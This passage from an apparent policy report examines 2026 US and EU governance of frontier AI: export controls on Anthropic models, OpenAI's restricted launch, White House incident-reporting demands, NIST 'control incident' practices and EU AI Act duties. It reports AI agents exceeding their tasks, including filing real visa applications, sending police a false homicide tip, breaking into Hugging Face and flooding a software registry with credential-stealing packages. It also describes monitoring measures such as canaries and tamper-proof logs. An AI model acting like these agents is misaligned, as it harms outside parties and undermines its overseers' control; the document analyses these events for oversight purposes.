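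Lutnick's legal argument was new. Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country, but Anthropic's customers were sending requests to a model that stayed on its servers. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown notes that BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that its export rules did not cover remote use of software if the user received no code or technology. A bill to let BIS control such remote use was still before Congress. Lutnick also restricted foreigners from every country under a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

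Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", reportedly including government agencies and major companies, from the model's licence requirement (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The public did not get Fable 5 until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

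By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported way around Fable's safeguards in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government came out of the dispute with a larger claim on the company's resources. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models, advance copies of its threat intelligence reports, staff to work alongside official testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

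### Whether Anthropic's notice led to the directive

The immediate trigger was information from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this on to officials.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He added that such letters, unlike export licences, don't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

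Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's report might have prompted a quick evaluation. But Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June, and it later wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, Kessler's account doesn't explain what finding justified the worldwide cutoff.

Anthropic's own briefings preceded the directive but probably did not cause it. Officials had known for more than two months what a Mythos-class model could do, and had tested Fable before its launch without stopping it, so the briefings do not explain the directive's timing. The new information between 9 and 12 June came from Amazon, whose researchers found it by testing the product. The briefings may have made officials readier to take a possible bypass of the safeguards seriously, because they understood what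 the model could do without them. But Anthropic had publicly described those abilities in April, so officials would have known much of this anyway.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI's notice had a much more direct effect. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before the directive to Anthropic, and had let the White House preview the model's abilities. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. A source told Axios that they made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Since the model was unreleased, officials almost certainly learned this from OpenAI.

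OpenAI agreed, and announced a limited preview on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, and Bloomberg reported that there would be 20 partners. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described the limit as a short-term step taken at the government's request. The company objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

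A source said on 7 July that, after further tests by CAISI, the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The company scheduled the launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's account in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

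The official was right that the order did not legally require OpenAI to wait, but the company had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. It had just seen Commerce force a rival's models offline, and according to Axios, Lutnick had told Altman that he wanted all relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6. Kessler was more open about the pressure at the July hearing, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order.

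### The unpublished framework

Trump had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for early access. On 3 August, the White House announced that they had finished on time, but declined to publish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had made the cyber test classified, but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

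Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described the framework's contents, citing sources who had attended or heard about White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.

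Those logs might reveal private use by a company's leaders. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the review might begin only after months of internal use. The framework also seems to leave much to the judgment of the reviewing officials, who come from several parts of the administration. It was unclear whom they would accept as trusted partners.

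Secrecy also makes the framework harder to join. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish the framework. Public information about the models may be shrinking too. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

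### From notice to appropriation

Appropriation here means the state taking control of a model that a private company developed. In the extreme case, nationalization, the state takes ownership. The argument that notice leads to appropriation has three premises: officials learn a model's value from the notice, this knowledge gives them leverage over the developer, and they turn that leverage into control over who can use the model.

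Officials saw enough value in Mythos to seek it for federal agencies despite the supply-chain dispute, but they could have learned of that value from the public announcement. Anthropic's private briefings gave the government more detail, slightly earlier. Notice would reveal much more about a model that a company meant to keep in-house, because there would be no public announcement.

The government's leverage came mainly from the law. BIS didn't need a briefing to send Anthropic the letter, which it sent after hearing from Amazon. But early notice let officials ask OpenAI to change a launch before it happened, which was easier for both sides than withdrawing a product already in use. Officials who know a release date can also make their request just before it, when a delay hurts the company most.

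The events support the premise about control most strongly. Between April and June, officials objected to new customers for Mythos Preview, approved a list of users for Mythos 5 and influenced who could try GPT-5.6. Access to the most capable models depended partly on the government's opinion of the customer. Agencies wanted the models too, so the officials controlling access were not neutral about who got it.

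The government did not take either company's model weights or profits, and both companies were selling their models to the public again within three weeks. Anthropic's high valuation in November suggests that investors did not expect the state to seize it. The events of 2026 therefore support a limited version of the argument, in which the state gains priority access and a temporary say over customers, but they are not evidence that notice leads to nationalization.

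### Two older secrecy laws

Two American laws show how telling the government about an invention can end private control more completely. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might harm national security if published. If an agency head concludes that it would, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent, even if the inventor never took government money. An inventor who breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but the government can keep renewing it.

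The Atomic Energy Act went further. The original 1946 version made the government the owner of all fissionable material, which powers reactors and bombs, and banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons. It also contained a notification duty, and the 1954 version still has one. Anyone who invents something useful in producing or using nuclear material must describe it fully to the government, unless they describe it in a patent application within a set time. Under the Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress later loosened state control of the civilian industry by letting companies own reactors under licence from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

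Neither law was written for AI models. A developer that protects its model as a trade secret does not apply for a patent on it, so the patent office never reviews it. Lutnick's letter was milder than a secrecy order in that it allowed sales to Americans in principle. But the Invention Secrecy Act lets inventors appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation, including for government use of the invention. Lutnick's controls applied "until further notice", and in August five Democratic senators were still asking the administration whether an affected company could see the evidence, reply to it or appeal (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

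The patent system also shows how people might respond to the threat of appropriation. An inventor who fears a secrecy order can keep the invention as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. An AI developer that expects officials to take over its best model has a similar reason to tell them as little as it can.

### Reasons to tell the government anyway

Some models may be dangerous enough for the government to stop them. Anthropic believes that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. A model that let thousands of criminals attack hospitals would justify quick intervention, and a government that knew about it before release could act before anyone was hurt.

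The case for the June directive was weaker than that. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much less capable ones, and all of them could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also supported its position in a letter to the government, Freifeld reports. Mayer Brown did think the public record gave some factual basis for the risk from foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. That risk is a good reason to keep the models from Chinese intelligence, but it does not explain why the ban also covered every Canadian.

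Another reply is that withholding notice would not have protected the companies, because the Amazon report showed that the government can learn about a model on sale without the developer's help. This is much less convincing for internal models. After the Hugging Face breach, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, noted that it had taken several days to identify OpenAI's model as responsible, and he urged the administration to seek more visibility into unreleased models (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

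Early notice might also spare a company a harsher intervention. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks, while GPT-5.6 reached selected partners at once and the public 13 days later. OpenAI's talks with the White House probably made the milder outcome possible. But Anthropic had also briefed officials and let them test Fable before release, and they still forced it offline. The Pentagon dispute may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, or they may have learned from the first intervention to act before a launch, but two cases are too few to tell.

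### Licensing by another name

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, considers the arrangement a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy, argues that the President now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. He also suggests that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content in return for allowing its release.

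Conner does not claim that either of these hypothetical abuses has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Parts of his argument are too strong. He calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order, but the order's disclaimer did not limit powers under other laws. He says the administration punishes companies that do not comply with its requests, but Anthropic had cooperated with testing before the directive.

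The administration believes that companies share models because early testing is sensible, and that they remain free to decide when to release them. Michael thought the companies had agreed to a good idea, and the source who described the request to OpenAI denied that the government was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed. This account is plausible for the testing, since some developers had agreed to it before the June order, but it is harder to reconcile with Kessler's remark about the tools BIS could use against companies that did not take part.

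The five senators warned that unpredictable intervention could also push customers toward Chinese models, because they cannot tell when the government might cut off an American one. The senators wrote that a blacklisted Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June directive. They want Congress to set public rules, as do Anthropic and Conner, who would give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would make it harder for officials to use a safety report as a pretext. It would also give the President firmer authority to stop a release than he had in June, so its value as a check would depend largely on how quickly a judge could overrule him.

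## The White House demand for incident reports in October 2026

In 2026 an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise filling in a US government form submitted real visa applications to the State Department. The practice copy had failed to load, so the model found the live form on the department's website and used it. It filed 20 incomplete applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. In another test, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

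Anthropic told the authorities about these incidents in early October. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body formed five days earlier, told all AI developers that reporting such incidents was "not optional". Its leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report.

### When Anthropic knew

The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a Polish report that draws on Axios. The model sent the police tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not notice it for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. That puts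 the discovery at about 28 September. Anthropic told the police in early October, and the police complained that it had taken roughly two months to detect and report the tip.

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. If it also found the visa applications around 28 September, it took about ten days to tell the State Department, but by then it had failed to notice the May application for at least four months. A deadline that starts at discovery, like California's 15 days, can shorten only the time between discovery and notification. It also gives a company a reason not to look very hard, since the deadline never applies to an incident that nobody finds. There is no evidence that Anthropic was avoiding discovery.

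Other developers were slow too. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A Reuters story published by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, says that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

### A demand without a law

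President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, using his administration's new name for AI. Five days later, Axios reported a statement from the force's leaders in *Exclusive: Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The leaders said companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and act quickly to repair any harm. They called this a critical national security responsibility and said late notification "will not be tolerated". They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and everyone affected, and to make amends to those it had harmed.

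According to TVN24, Axios noted that the leaders had specified no penalty or means of enforcement. They do not seem to have cited a statute either, and the White House cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. The force's later conduct suggests that its leaders knew this. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the force did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, gave the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). In mid-November the administration still had not announced any mandatory requirement, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

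Officials could have made the demand binding under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to require reports from AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can also order companies to answer questions in writing under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In January 2024 it used this power to make Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their investors describe their partnerships. Under either law, officials would have had to define what they wanted to know, which the October statement left vague.

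MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the force, instead pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Product liability mainly lets people recover damages from a company whose product has injured them, so it would do little to make a developer tell the State Department about 20 harmless forms.

A developer would still be unwise to ignore the White House after what the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had done to Anthropic earlier in the year. But without a written rule, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it complied. Officials could accept a ten-day delay from one developer and punish another for the same delay.

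Anthropic, the first company to feel this pressure, had reported its own incidents. The force's leaders had reason to criticise it, since its models had been contacting real government offices for months without the company noticing. But a competitor that found a similar incident in its old logs might conclude that staying silent was safer, because the government had no independent way to find out.

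### Who receives the reports

Four officials lead the force. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the country's spy agencies. Kupor runs the government's personnel office and used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm a16z. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC. Emil Michael is the Pentagon under secretary who approved the supply-chain memo against Anthropic.

At the 15 October meeting, the force assigned Michael to design the reporting process. Stan reports that the process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for such reports, but the administration has not published the standards.

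One clear advantage the force has over California's emergency office is that its members can call on the NSA and the government's best model testers, so they should be able to understand a technical report and act on it quickly. Clayton said they immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. He also told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat".

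The officials responsible for policing incidents also work for the government's heaviest users of AI. Suppose a developer discovers that an AI agent in a secret Pentagon programme has started collecting information about Americans without being asked. The developer would report this through a process designed by Michael, whose department runs the programme. If an intelligence agency were using a model for illegal surveillance, the developer would report it to a body chaired by the head of intelligence. Either man might handle the report properly, but he would have strong reasons to keep it quiet.

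Michael's position is especially awkward for Anthropic, which is still fighting the supply-chain designation in court. A candid incident report might give him more evidence against the company. No public evidence shows that he has used one this way.

### What would make the recipient independent

The force does not appear to have any of the main protections that legislators usually give a regulator when they want it to be independent of political leaders.

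| Protection | How it helps | The Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Officials can outlast the leader who appointed them | None; the force has 120 days to make recommendations |
| Removal only for cause | A leader must show neglect or misconduct to dismiss them | None for their work on the force |
| Its own budget | A leader cannot punish the regulator by cutting off its money | None announced |
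| A right to publish | The regulator can warn the public without a leader's permission | None in law; the force advises the President |

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day period. The President can remove Clayton, Kupor and Michael from their main jobs at will. Ferguson has more protection on paper, because FTC commissioners serve seven-year terms and the law lets the President remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

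The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, it refused to extend the restriction to an agency with a single powerful director, and it read the 1935 decision narrowly, as covering groups of experts who do not wield substantial executive power. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without claiming they had done anything wrong. That May, the Court let him keep members of two other agencies out of office, though it suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because of its unusual structure and history. In September it also let him keep one of the FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case.

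Congress therefore cannot protect the sole head of a new AI regulator from dismissal by the President. A multi-member commission was long the safer design, but legislators have not been able to count on it since 2025. Congress has not given the Super Intelligence Force any protection against removal, whatever protection remains possible after Slaughter's case. The removal cases do not stop Congress from requiring an agency to publish what it learns, so publication may be the easiest of the four protections to write into law.

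A serious argument for keeping the President in charge is that voters can throw him out if he ignores dangerous models, but not a commissioner with years left in her term. An independent commission might also become too friendly with the companies it regulates, and no elected official could easily correct it. This argument works best when voters can see what the President did, and they can't if he ignores an incident he learned of from a confidential report.

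The President's opinion matters a great deal under this arrangement. In mid-September Trump told a technology summit that fears about AI were "all a hoax", but also that "we have to be careful", International Business Times UK reports. He created the force a few weeks later, which suggests that public pressure had some effect on him. That pressure may have less effect on how he responds to reports the public never hears about.

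The administration's earlier, unpublished framework for testing models before release included no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The force's leaders wanted Anthropic to be open with the public, but they have not promised to publish the reports they receive.

### The practices of 16 October

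The day after the force's first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test AI agents. NIST's model-testing centre, CAISI, also worked on them.

The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to limit the agents' task or keep humans in charge. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI is the source of the problem. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may cause both kinds of incident at once.

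A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If a network filter had stopped Anthropic's model from reaching the real visa form, the attempt would probably have counted as a near miss.

These definitions are much broader than California's. A control incident does not require a death, a billion-dollar loss or even a victim outside the company. The visa applications, the false police tip and the breach of Hugging Face all seem to qualify. If all developers followed the practices, officials would hear about many events that California's law leaves out.

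To shorten the long delays in discovering incidents, the agencies also want developers to keep logs that agents cannot alter and to plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not. A canary on the open internet connection might have exposed the visa applications in May. Developers should test their monitoring with simulated attacks, assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. After an incident, they should reconstruct what happened and find the cause before restarting the agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before training starts or resumes.

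The agencies told developers to obey any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. They invited developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's centre and with the NSA's new Super Intelligence Security Center. They also recommended that developers tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Public disclosure would do most to prevent officials from suppressing a report, but the developer decides when disclosure is appropriate.

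The NSA is capable of handling incident reports, but it has a conflict of interest because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A report that an AI agent escaped through an unknown software flaw would help it do either job. The agency might tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it secret for its own use.

A more basic limit is the word "uninstructed". The chief executive who uses his company's model to break into politicians' phones has instructed it, so this is not a control incident. The agencies also treat an agent as instructed if an attacker hid commands in material it was reading, or if someone deliberately built a backdoor into the model. In most cases, the definition would exclude a model that an insider had secretly trained to serve him, as well as one that spied on the President's opponents because an official told it to.

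The agencies had a sensible reason for making this distinction. Engineers need to distinguish an agent that goes wrong by itself from one that a person has misused, because the remedies are different. But a government that collects only the first kind of report will learn almost nothing about people who use models that work as instructed to gain power. NIST is considering new guidance on both AI misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, but that guidance would probably be voluntary too.

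The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that the practices neglect victims. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an advanced agent at the time, so the agencies did not write the practices for them. His company sells security services to such organisations, but he is right that they hold valuable evidence. A victim's logs can show what an agent did even if the agent has tampered with its developer's records.

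### Whom the November liability advice protects

A candid incident report shows what failed and when engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. On 12 November the force discussed how to make companies less afraid of legal trouble, but news reports differed on which companies it meant.

According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg, the force advised agencies to relax their liability policies so that AI companies would report serious incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the limits on liability should last 12 months and might be extended. Reuters described legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, that disclose attacks and weaknesses,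 and treated standards for AI developers as a separate subject.

The task force's text supports the Reuters account. *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, by Geller, quotes its reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". Geller reports that the task force wants regulators not to act against companies that suffer a cyberattack because AI overwhelmed their defences. This describes a victim, such as a bank whose security failed, not the developer whose agent broke in. An AI company could benefit if it were the victim, as Hugging Face was in July, but the advice would not protect OpenAI from regulators for attacking it.

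The advice may still make it easier to catch developers that don't report attacks. A bank that does not fear a fine has less reason to hide an attack, and its report might identify a developer that had not reported it. The bank also has little reason to protect the developer's reputation. But if the bank reports only to officials, the public may be no better informed.

The relief is also limited because the force was advising federal regulators. Customers could still sue a bank that lost their data, and state attorneys general could still investigate it. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the administration did not say whether reporting would be voluntary or how the relief would relate to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about digital threats and was due to expire in December.

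### The accord, the FTC and the Justice Department

The administration has also relied on an agreement that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised to use outside auditors and to guard against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended behaviour by their models. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

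On 3 December the force met the six companies and set dates for some of this work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

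Better controls might have stopped the visa applications, and an auditor might discover an incident that a company had missed or hidden. But none of the milestones the White House announced requires the auditor to tell the government. Kupor had suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. A board can restrain a chief executive if its members are willing to challenge him, but they have a financial interest in the company's success.

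The FTC can go further because it can compel companies to hand over evidence. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. If the FTC found that a developer had deceived customers about safety, it could sue. Ferguson's place on the force could help the investigation by giving him access to incident reports, but it also means the companies would be reporting to someone who is investigating them. The Justice Department set up its own task force on AI misuse in November, and federal prosecutors can use grand juries to obtain evidence of crimes.

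Neither agency's powers create a general duty to report, and the President appointed the leaders of both. The agencies could punish a developer that had broken an existing law if they learned of it and chose to act. The Super Intelligence Force is due to send Trump its recommendations by about 12 February 2027. It may then ask him for mandatory reporting, which its leaders described in October as if it already existed.

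## Reports to the European Union, Australia and other governments

An American president can control every federal office that receives a developer's reports, but cannot dismiss officials in Brussels or Canberra. A foreign government might therefore act on a report that the US government had suppressed. The European Union is best placed to do this, because its rules apply to American companies that sell their models in Europe. As of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required reporting of incidents involving general-purpose AI.

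### What developers must tell Brussels

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but it must still send the notice. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

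When the model goes on the market, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must send a longer report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report details the model's risks, test results and safeguards. The Code is a voluntary rulebook that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes the tests, documents and incident reports as a pipeline in which the tests produce evidence that regulators can check.

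Developers' third duty is to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code defines this phrase by setting deadlines that run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
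|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California makes such follow-up optional. The EU also sets a much lower threshold for harm, since one death is enough.

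However, the definition of a serious incident has a gap, which Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch explain in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems, the products built on a model, and did not adapt it when they added rules for the models themselves. It covers harm to "property", which seems to mean physical objects. The attack on Hugging Face damaged no physical objects and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report it.

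The Commission's guidelines get around this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as the Code does. Neither document binds a court, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that a court should follow them because the duty exists to tell officials about growing risks and EU judges interpret laws partly by their purpose. This is a good argument, but the wording of the Act would support a company that wanted to stay silent. It is also unclear whether companies must report near misses.

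### Models that are not on the European market

Most of these duties apply only to models on the EU market. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed model report is due only once a model is on that market. For a model that stays in-house, the main document is the company's general safety framework, which may contain little information about any particular model. The company also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

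The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and its exemption for systems built solely for scientific research is narrow. But its definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the Union. A chief executive who kept a powerful model for himself and four researchers in San Francisco could say that he had neither sold nor used it in Europe.

A broader exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concluded that this exemption probably put the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI was running an internal test of an unreleased model. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before they release a model.

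One reply is that the exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. Another comes from a Commission official, who told Euronews that the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

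The other reply is that a released model also took part. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but some of the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. LawAI argues that once Sol brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI had to describe every model that played a significant part, including the one it never meant to sell. This argument depends partly on luck, because OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for saying nothing if only the unreleased model had been involved.

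### Powers, secrecy and the military exclusion

The AI Office answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, so it is not an independent regulator. Her colleagues negotiate trade with the United States, and her job includes making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on things other than dangerous models, such as helping European companies adopt AI.

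Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a small developer risks a fine more than 15 times California's maximum. Unlike California's emergency office, the Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. These powers would not stop a developer from using a model at its American headquarters, but few developers would want to lose their European customers.

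The public will see little of what the Office receives. EU officials must protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, and the Act does not require them to publish incident reports or even a list of them. A journalist can request a copy under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation. Members of the European Parliament can question Virkkunen, but without published reports they may not know what to ask.

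The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The special version of Claude that American intelligence agencies used would almost certainly have been excluded. A developer that sold the same model to European businesses would still have to report on that business, but it could argue that the law did not cover the Pentagon's use of its own version. The exclusion exists partly because it also protects European governments. If a French or Hungarian security service misused a model, EU regulators might have no right to a report.

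### What OpenAI reported

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They said Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had also informed them privately first. If OpenAI learned of its role only just before its announcement on 21 July, it met the Code's five-day deadline. The Commission did not yet have the power to fine anyone when OpenAI reported the attack.

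In the first public response, on 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "good collaboration" with OpenAI but declined to give details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Outsiders could not tell from that statement whether officials were pressing the company hard or had decided to leave it alone.

In a less flattering incident in May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, LawAI reports. Independent security researchers revealed this in September. The Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could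 not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The case for reporting was strong only if the researchers were right, and the AI Office could not examine that question until it learned of the incident.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki for programmers and used it as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* says that Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the company had sent a report. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that it had not. The Commission does not publish a list of the reports it receives, so readers cannot check which account is correct.

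In August the Commission sent the largest AI companies formal questions about how they secured their models, used outside experts to test them and monitored them after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which officials had found insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent those two companies further questions about the incidents themselves.

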